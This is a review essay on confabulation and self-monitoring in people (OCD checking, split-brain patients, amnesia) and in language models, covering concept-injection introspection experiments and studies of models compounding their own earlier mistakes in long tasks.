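People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often check things repeatedly, such as whether they locked the door or turned off the stove. Mazor and colleagues point out that these actions are habitual, like the ones confabulating patients falsely remember, but people with OCD doubt actions they really did. In one study, people diagnosed with OCD tended to mistake real actions for imagined ones, while people with milder checking habits tended to mistake imagined actions for real ones.

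Checkers may check repeatedly partly because they don't trust their memories, and partly because their memories are less accurate. *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?* (Dar, Sarna and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 studies. People with OCD were both less accurate and less confident than other people, but the difference in confidence was larger, so they distrusted their memories more than their accuracy would justify.

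Checking may itself increase people's distrust of their memory. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy people check the same thing repeatedly. *What Checkers Actually Check* reports that their memories of it became less vivid and detailed, and that they became less confident in those memories. Perhaps many nearly identical checks are hard to tell apart afterwards. Hume's mathematician, by contrast, grows more confident each time he goes through a proof. If checking makes an unsure person even less sure, she has no natural point at which to stop.

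Other researchers suspect different causes. *Memory Functions in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* describes checkers' memory for past events as relatively intact but reports weaknesses in working memory and in remembering to do things later. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* notes that several studies did not find low confidence, and that a strong feeling of responsibility may make low confidence worse.

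Distrust of one's own mind also seems to make checks less useful. *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* reports an experiment with people from the general population. Participants with the least trust in their own minds adjusted their checking less to the difficulty of the task, so they were less likely to save their checks for the judgments that needed them.

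### Explaining what the other half of the brain did

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, what the patient sees to the left of centre reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. The left hemisphere usually produces speech.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* recounts another test, in which a patient's right hemisphere, which could read, saw the words "stand up". He stood and said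 he had needed to stretch.

Information about the snow and the command never reached the speaking hemisphere, so it had not forgotten them. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of these experiments, proposed that the left hemisphere routinely makes up explanations for whatever the person does. A more modest explanation is that the patient saw what his hand had picked and inferred a reason, as an onlooker would. In the choice blindness experiments, people with intact brains also explained choices they had not made, so this does not require a severed connection between the hemispheres. The experimenter may also have encouraged an answer by asking "why did you do that?", which implies that the person knows.

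Patients don't always find an explanation for what they did. *Split-Brain* describes a man known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" was shown to his right hemisphere. He had no idea why he had drawn it, but he could tell that something needed explaining. A patient who accepts a plausible explanation, such as the one about the chicken shed, has no reason to look for the real cause, so it can make a mistake harder to find than no explanation would.

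Researchers also disagree about whether the right hemisphere knows what it is doing in the way a person does. Some think that all split-brain patients have two separate streams of consciousness. Others suspect that in some patients, years of illness had already changed what the right hemisphere could do.

### What single cases can establish

These conditions rarely damage only one ability. After H.M. died in 2008, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014) examined his brain and found that a significant amount of hippocampal tissue had survived. They also found widespread damage to the connections between brain regions and a small injury at the front left of the brain. Wearing had lost much of his general knowledge as well as his memory of events, and Sacks suspected damage to his frontal lobes. So when Wearing could name only six composers, he might have forgotten the others or lost track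 of how many he had already named.

The best-known case reports describe unusual patients. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, calls H.M. probably the best-known single patient in the history of neuroscience. Scientists studied him for five decades because his memory loss was so severe and his other abilities were so well preserved. Someone who forgets half of her morning and manages with a notebook is less likely to become the subject of a case report. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* notes that other people with amnesia have used diaries to cope, but there is no evidence that H.M. did, perhaps because he found such notes hard to write and to understand later. His case may therefore overstate the difficulties of people with amnesia who can use a written record.

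Group studies such as Schnider's are more reliable than single case reports because they compare patients who have similar memory loss but make different mistakes. Transient global amnesia lets doctors compare a person during an attack with the same person after recovery. But the attacks are short and unpredictable, which leaves little time to give someone the same long task with and without notes.

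## Experiments on whether language models can report their earlier internal states

In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept to a language model's activations without changing the text. This is close to putting a thought into a person's mind at a known moment and then asking whether she noticed it, which nobody can do. The text doesn't show whether a concept was injected, so if the model can detect the injection, it must be using information about its internal state.

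### How concept injection works

Lindsey first needed an activation pattern for each of 50 words. He asked a Claude model to tell him about a word and recorded its activations at one layer just before it began to answer. He then subtracted the average activations for many other words, which removed whatever all such requests have in common:

$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}$$

Here $a_c$ stands for the activations for the word $c$, $\bar{a}$ for the average, and $v_c$ for the pattern that is left.

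Next he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he injected nothing. In the others he added the pattern to the activations $h$ at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. If it is too high, the model produces incoherent text.

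A model injected with a concept tends to start talking about it, and could infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested in 2025, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the models never reported an injected thought.

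Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the models say yes more often by making the same injections while asking unrelated questions that the models normally answer with no. "Yes" answers did not increase. Opus 4.1 did best with patterns for abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger before it noticed any of them, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

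The model did much better when Lindsey explained the experiment to it. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A model that has to be told what to look for would catch few problems in ordinary use.

In another test, Lindsey injected the concept of an unrelated word while each model read a sentence. All the models did well above chance at both reporting the word and copying out the sentence, so they could distinguish the injected concept from the text.

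In the main experiment, the injection continued while the model answered, so the model was reporting a current state. To test access to an earlier state, the researchers have to stop the injection before they question the model.

### Injecting into the past

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could detect an earlier injection. They wrote a first exchange between the user and the model in advance and injected a concept only while the model was processing that exchange. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether they had injected anything. The exchange was worded the same way in every trial, so an injection could affect the answer only through the key-value cache, which stores the results of earlier processing.

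The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". At first it was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent after one, so the model appeared not to detect the injection. They then added a document that explained how a model could reach its earlier states through the cache and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent after one.

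The model's intermediate layers contained a clearer signal than its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, a technique called the logit lens. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 1 around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks information about an earlier state.

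The explanatory document probably did not work by teaching the model how to read its cache. The model did about as well when the question wrongly described the intervention as retraining. It was most accurate, at 84 percent, when the researchers gave it meaningless filler text and then asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, which is worse than guessing.

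The researchers also asked the 32-billion-parameter model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it nearly always recognised "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, for nine equally likely concepts. With the explanatory document and an accurate question, its choices carried 1.05 bits.

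Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that this may not be recognition. An injection can make the word "death" more likely to come up later, even if the model does not detect that the concept was part of an earlier state. Nisbett and Wilson's students likewise named the detergent Tide more often after memorising "ocean-moon", without knowing why.

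### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, and counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported 53.9 percent of the injections and Llama 31.7 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. With no false alarms in 30 trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

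The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named it in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. The grading counted related words as correct, so the wrong guesses were necessarily unrelated to the concept. Since the 13.9 percent therefore includes near misses, partial knowledge of the concept must have been rare.

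Qwen seems to have given a default answer, since it assigns "apple" a probability of 97 percent when someone simply asks it to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

They also found that they could affect naming more than noticing. In one experiment, they altered the conversation so that the model seemed to have said the concept word, such as "Bread", for no reason before the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of noticing the injection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the stray word never led either model to report one, so the models were not simply reacting to odd text.

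In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, which is further evidence that a model can detect a disturbance after it has ended. But when the injection was at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the right concept less often than before.

A continuing injection may gradually push the model's words towards the concept, so that the model eventually names it without having recognised it at the start. The timing of the guesses fits this explanation, because wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer on average, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words for injections at one layer.

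### When a yes is not a detection

Small models can pass a yes-or-no test for detecting injections just because injections make them more likely to say yes. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections had this effect on Llama 3.1 8B whatever the question was. The size of the effect on the question about injections correlated at .999 with its size on factual questions whose correct answer was no.

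Larger models do not seem to have this general tendency, but they can be suggestible about questions that resemble the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen3-235B that they might give it hands it could feel. At one setting where the model was good at noticing injections, it said it had hands in 29 percent of its answers under injection. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3 percent. At the same layers, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so suggestion does not explain all of its reports, though it may explain some.

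At many other layers, Qwen was about as likely to report an injection into a different model, whose state it could not know, as into itself. At the remaining layers, it was more likely to report an injection into itself, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence of direct access. They became less confident after finding that a longer version of the question about Qwen itself also produced few reports.

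Asking a model where its processing was disturbed avoids this problem, because a tendency to say yes doesn't help it answer. Hahami and colleagues showed models several sentences, disturbed the processing of one, and asked which it was. Models with a billion parameters did no better than chance. The ability to locate the disturbance appeared reliably at two to three billion parameters and generally improved with size. The researchers could also train this ability directly, using examples of a model's own disturbed processing.

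### From a disturbance to an answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a model that turn an injection into a report, working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that some components, which they call gates, are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". Other components, called evidence carriers, respond to particular kinds of deviation in the activations and suppress the gates.

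*Mechanisms of introspective awareness* reports hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with only a small effect, and far fewer gates. Interfering with the most important gates during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying their activity from an injected run into a normal one made the model report an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time.

This arrangement would explain how a model can detect something without being able to identify it. Many different deviations act on the same gates, so the gates can signal that something is unusual while losing most of the information about what it was. Naming the concept seems to depend largely on other, later parts of the network. Macar and colleagues tested naming separately by prefilling the response with a statement that the model had detected a thought, so it only had to name one. Interfering with the gates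 lowered success at naming from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, a much smaller drop than for detection.

Whether the model notices an injection still depends on the concept. Gemma reported injections of "trees" 97 percent of the time and never reported "monuments". Macar and colleagues tested whether the patterns for the concepts it noticed all pointed along one direction in the activations that favours "yes". Swapping the part of the pattern along this direction between concepts changed detection substantially, but so did swapping the rest of the pattern. In 23.3 percent of the tested pairs of easily noticed concepts, Gemma detected an injection of the difference between the two patterns whichever one they subtracted from the other, which a single direction favouring "yes" could not explain.

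The ability to tell injections from normal trials came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested published versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of training. Learning to imitate example answers did not help, but direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, did. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the preferences. It did not depend on any particular subject matter in the training data, and it is unclear why comparing ordinary answers has this effect.

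Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts and that this suppresses accurate reports as well as false ones. They also trained one small addition to the activations, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, without increasing false alarms.

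In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model locates it. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and scored only the first token of the answer. On average, three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right word in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. These figures are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The question's format also affected the models' answers. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials without an injection.

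Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier positions. Changing the first group affected whether the model named any position, while changing the second, which had only one or two heads in each model, affected which position it named. The second group got its information mostly from the token just after the disturbed word, so it used a trace that the disturbance had left later in the text. When the researchers restored the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even if the second group still carried the location.

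However, locating a disturbance may be quite easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence among nine from OLMo 3 32B's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end of base-model training, before the model was trained as an assistant, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time.

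The disturbances in that comparison were four times the size of a typical activation, so it would be surprising if they left no trace. The model still had to learn to report the trace, and it did much worse (37.7 percent) when the disturbance began at a later layer. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks does not necessarily mean that a model has broad access to its own processing.

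### Words the model did not choose

In the experiments so far, researchers created a state and then asked the model about it. Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states to check their own words. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, models usually answered that it was an accident.

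He then injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations for the part of the conversation before the prefill. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, most strongly in Opus 4 and 4.1. It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. This resembles choice blindness, although in choice blindness studies the experimenters changed the outcome and left the memory alone.

Injecting a random concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefill. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared, and not only on the text.

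Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with an earlier prediction of what it would say. Alternatively, the injection might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and the model might then have worked out afresh that "bread" was a natural reply. This would be reconstruction from an altered record of the question. Lindsey describes recomputing an answer and reading a stored intention as two ends of a spectrum, and the experiment does not show where on it the model falls.

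Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) later examined this kind of intention more closely in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Across 50 attempts at each request, the assistant version chose the same topic far more consistently than the version without assistant training, which suggests that the assistant version had more or less settled on a topic before writing. When they prefilled the start of its answer with a different topic, the model was less certain of its later words.

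The researchers then asked the model to answer and say afterwards whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When they did prefill it, for example with "Haggis is", the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across the five subjects tested. When they then replaced the cache entries for the open request with entries from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

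The researchers could also cause the reverse mistake. When the model had chosen its own food, it correctly said that its answer was not prefilled. But when they put the haggis entries into its cache, it could wrongly say that the answer was prefilled. They produced this mistake in all eight subjects they tried. In both directions, they could change the model's verdict by editing the entries after it had finished its answer, so it must have made the comparison only when it had to report.

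The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on the cached past and that a false past makes the verdict wrong. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the cached entries as a stored intention, but the new entries came from a different question, one that mentioned haggis. A model that used them only to check the question would also judge that an answer about pizza didn't fit, even if they held no record of a planned answer. To isolate an intention, researchers would have to change the planned topic while leaving the cached record of the question intact.

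### Recognising one's own text

A model might also recognise its own writing without remembering writing it. Lindsey's review of earlier work describes mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could sometimes tell their own text from text by people or other models, and that training made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent recognition, because the models they tested picked the answer that seemed best.

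Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for recognition that a model does not put into words. They measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Five assistant models read answers to the same 20 questions, and each had the lowest entropy when reading its own. The difference was about 0.1 to 0.4 for models of around 70 billion parameters and roughly zero for models of about two billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show it before its assistant training.

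This need not mean that a model recognizes the text as its own. Its own phrasing may simply be predictable to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, and increasing it made the model less certain about the next token. But this representation played no part in the model's verdicts about prefills. Transferring only the parts of the cache's effect that involved surprise or uncertainty did not change the verdict, and transferring only the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore react differently to its own text and still need another mechanism to say whether it wrote it.

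### Does detection count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments do not yet show introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own. They point out that a model also uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

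Some experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues showed each model example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels as well as the model, using only the embeddings of the input words. When they chose labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

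Concept injection meets the first condition because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the model detects. In their experiment, they changed nothing inside the model, but told it in a prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which both did well on Lindsey's original test, still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and strongly favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed.

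Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues reply that such detection can itself be introspective. They count a report as introspective access if a change inside the model causes it by an internal route and the report does not just put that change directly into words. Their task also requires a model to choose among ten positions, so it is less likely to succeed by accident. They find that separate components affect whether the model reports anything and which position it reports.

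The reply is convincing about access but does not show whether the second condition is met, since separate parts for detecting and locating a change could work without any self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues accept that their test could not settle this either, because a model might monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. They call for evidence from inside models and cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step towards it.

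Whichever side is right, the failure to tell a strange prompt from an injection can lead an agent to look for the cause of a problem in the wrong place. If the agent blames its own processing for something a user wrote, it may discard good work.

### Reports on ordinary internal states

Injected concepts are foreign to a model, so success in reporting them may be weak evidence of what it can report about its normal operation. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur on every token. Many current models contain groups of components called experts, and at each layer a router chooses a few of them to process each token. Geiping asked the models questions such as which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. With 256 experts, a random guess would be correct once in 256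 tries on average.

Training changes a model's internal states, so an answer about them that was correct earlier in training may become wrong. Geiping avoided this by taking each correct answer from the current version of the model. The models learned to answer many of the questions, including some about which experts they had used while answering an earlier question. They did not learn to answer others, such as how much of the total weight the top expert had received.

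Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and treats it as separate from introspection. It still involves reporting an earlier internal state, and an observer who knows the network can check every answer. But a model might answer by working out which expert it would normally use for "cat", without reading which one it did use. In training, Geiping gave less weight to answers that a simple lookup table could predict, which makes this shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out.

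Tiny rounding differences between two ways of running the same model sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts it uses. In these cases the model could usually name one of the two, but it was effectively guessing which one it had used. Its reports were accurate only about what it tends to do in that situation. But when Geiping artificially changed the choice of expert, models that had gone through both stages of training reported the new choice above chance in most versions of the test, although they had not been trained to report such changes. Their reports were therefore probably based on some trace of the event, though not a fine-grained one.

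### Noticing, naming and recalling an intention

The evidence is strongest for models' ability to notice a disturbance in their internal states. Some models can do this better than anyone who has only the text, even after the disturbance has ended, so they have a form of privileged access to an earlier state. An observer who can also read the activations may do better than the model, as Rubin's classifier did, but needs labeled examples to learn from. The models' ability is unreliable, and rewording the question can make it appear or disappear.

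Models are much worse at identifying what a disturbance was than at detecting that one occurred. Information about the concept survives in the cache, but nobody has cleanly separated recognising an earlier concept from being more likely to say its name. A model's report that something happened therefore deserves more trust than its report of what it was.

The prefill experiments show that models use their cached earlier states when they judge whether they meant to say something. It remains unclear whether they find an intention there or only a record of the question, from which they work out what they would have said. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation of his results is that models have several narrow mechanisms, each suited to one kind of report. In Opus 4.1, injections affected the prefill test most at a layer just past the middle of the network, while the model's noticing of injections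 peaked about two thirds of the way through. Being good at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of being good at another.

None of these abilities would necessarily help a model catch an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model adding a column of figures gets 152 instead of 162. If it was confident of 152, it wrote the figure it intended to write, so a check against its intentions finds nothing wrong. The processing that led to the mistake may also look normal, since the model makes such mistakes in normal operation. A check of this kind should catch words that someone else inserted, and perhaps an unlikely token that the system picked at random. To catch a confident mistake, the model would have to do the sum again.

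## Experiments in which language models read back their own mistakes

A language model that keeps a running total over a long conversation has all its earlier totals in its context, including any wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues used a task like this to test whether models that read their old mistakes make more new ones.

The researchers gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the total and wrote down only the result. If "alone" is worth 46 and "doubt" is worth −64, the correct totals after those two words are 46 and −18. The model only had to carry out these steps. It didn't need to plan, because the researchers chose the words, or to recall anything from its training, because the dictionary stayed in its context.

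The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. The models made almost no mistakes over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They made more mistakes when they had to keep a running total, especially if they also had to look up numbers.

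### Changing the errors in the history

The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out whether the conversation's length or earlier mistakes caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with their own in the same format, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

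With an error-free history, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The more errors the researchers added to the history, the worse the models did. Length affected larger models less, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history had no errors. But errors in the history made larger models less accurate too, and the effect grew with size, perhaps partly because a nearly perfect model has more accuracy to lose.

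The planted answers were prefills, so the experiment shows that reading mistakes is enough to cause more of them.

### Models that reason before they answer

When the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 no longer changed with the number of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, still did worse after histories with more errors, although they wrote a chain of thought.

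Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why models aren't sensitive to their old errors when reasoning is switched on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may reason about each turn more independently. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because the same trained Qwen3 models were sensitive to old errors when reasoning was switched off.

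In their written reasoning, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests that they escaped the old mistakes by ignoring those answers and adding up all the words again. However, a model that did this after a wrong total would be marked wrong under the paper's own scoring, because its correct new total would not follow from the wrong one. Either the researchers scored this test differently, or the models used the previous total without mentioning it. Sinha and colleagues do not discuss the point, but it matters for understanding what reasoning does, because adding everything up again corrects the old mistake, while building on the previous total only avoids adding a new one.

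Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. When the researchers gave them many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Without reasoning, even very large models could add no more than about six.

### A shorter memory and a request to check

The researchers also showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it could see, the more turns it completed. This approach works for a running sum, but it would fail on a task that depends on something from fifty turns ago. A shorter history contains fewer past mistakes and is also easier to read, so this test alone does not show which change helped.

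Asking models to check themselves worked less well. At every turn, the researchers told the model to check its previous total and, if necessary, redo the whole sum. Gemma models improved at first, but the checks took up so much of the context that accuracy collapsed sooner than it would have without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

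### Why old mistakes might lead to new ones

Sinha and colleagues propose that self-conditioning comes from training. A model learns to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes will probably continue with more. The same ability helps a model work out a task from a few examples in a prompt. One observation that fits this explanation is that models without reasoning training stopped writing a chain of thought when the researchers removed it from earlier turns, although the instructions still asked for one. But they did not compare models with different training to test the explanation directly.

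In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested a related effect in AI agents, which are language models that act by running commands or using other software. When an agent's command fails, the system usually adds the command and the error message to the context and lets the model continue. Gumaan measured how this changed the probability that six small models would repeat the failed command. When the models chose among four possible commands, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6 to 54 percent.

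To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not mention whether the command had worked. If $a$ is the failed command and $C$ the context before it, the total change splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid C,\text{failure})}{P(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid C,\text{neutral})}{P(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{P(a\mid C,\text{failure})}{P(a\mid C,\text{neutral})}$$

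Having the command in the context at all accounted for 83 percent of the harm, and the error message added the rest. Telling the model not to repeat the command did not help, but replacing the exact command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.

This is good evidence that models tend to continue their context even when it contains a warning. But the models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the command's wording had less effect in the larger ones. Copying also can't explain the running sum, because the correct total changes each time and an old total would rarely look like a plausible next step. The model would have to pick up something more general there, such as that the answers in this conversation are often wrong.

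The content of an earlier answer can also influence a later one. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote in "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how much this changed its second. In every model, removing one direction from the activations eliminated at least 83 percent of the effect, while removing a random direction usually left most of it.

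Some of this influence is reasonable, since someone who has called chess a sport has a reason to think it is demanding. But a wrong first answer would influence the second in the same way. The influence can also work against consistency. In one Qwen model, pushing the activations further along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 96 percent of questions. None of the models reasoned before answering.

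Sinha and colleagues contrast self-conditioning with people, who they say typically get better at a task with practice, but they did not test any people. Practice also differs because a person usually finds out which attempts failed and changes as she learns, while a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. A person who took over a long sheet of totals, believing she had written them and unaware that many were wrong, would be a closer comparison, and she might well become careless too.

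### Carrying a wrong number forward

A model can also keep an old mistake without making any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated several kinds of error by giving Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a short code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

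Over 20 runs and 8,000 steps, the model never lost count. Its mistakes in copying and adding stayed fairly rare, although Serval could not rule out a modest increase. But the risk of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second. The model missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, and it began to report new codes as duplicates. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 records back.

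This decline does not seem to require self-conditioning. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the run, errors about duplicates still became more common later. This result rests on only ten late errors across two machines, but it is a reason not to attribute every decline in a long task to the model's earlier mistakes.

Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own lines so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model had added one correctly each time, so all those later steps would be correct by Sinha's scoring. The earlier lines were still in its context and showed the jump, but the model did not use them to correct the count.

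When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later record, the model corrected itself within two steps in every run. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. It lost count in none when the true count followed the block, but in 19 when neutral text of the same length followed instead. A single reminder was less reliable. After one, the model counted correctly again for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs in which it had lost count, but it went wrong again in four of those eight.

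The reminders show that a model can rely on an accurate outside record instead of its own. But they had to come from someone who already knew the right number, so an agent working alone would need some way to produce that record.

### Mistakes that lead to whole families of mistakes

In a chain of thought, one mistake can affect several later steps, each of which affects others. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the result a "forest of errors". They used language models to find every mistake in a piece of reasoning and to judge which earlier mistake, if any, led to each one. Each mistake not caused by an earlier one is the root of a tree.

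On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's first attempt at a solution contained an average of about seven trees of mistakes, each with a root mistake that led to others, and seven mistakes per tree. When the researchers corrected only the later mistakes in a tree, new ones kept appearing. Correcting the root greatly slowed the appearance of new mistakes, even when the root had already led to others. Similarly, if the woman with the column of figures corrected her final total but left the wrong 152 on the page, anyone who later worked from the 152 would go wrong again.

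Many reasoning models solve a problem and then try it again in another way before answering. Jiang and colleagues found that these later attempts contained more mistakes and rarely corrected a wrong first answer. On two sets of hard problems, their figures imply a correction rate of only about 1 to 8 percent, depending on the model. They also report that answers went from right to wrong in 13 to 21 percent of cases, but this excludes problems the model got right throughout. The risk to a correct first answer is therefore lower than those percentages if the model can solve most of the problems.

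The researchers also told Qwen3-8B that there was a mistake early in its reasoning. On its first attempt, it properly corrected the mistake 67 percent of the time. On later attempts, it mostly made what they call fake corrections, changing the wording but still reasoning from the same mistake. As an agent gets further from a mistake, more of its work depends on that mistake, so it has more to find and withdraw.

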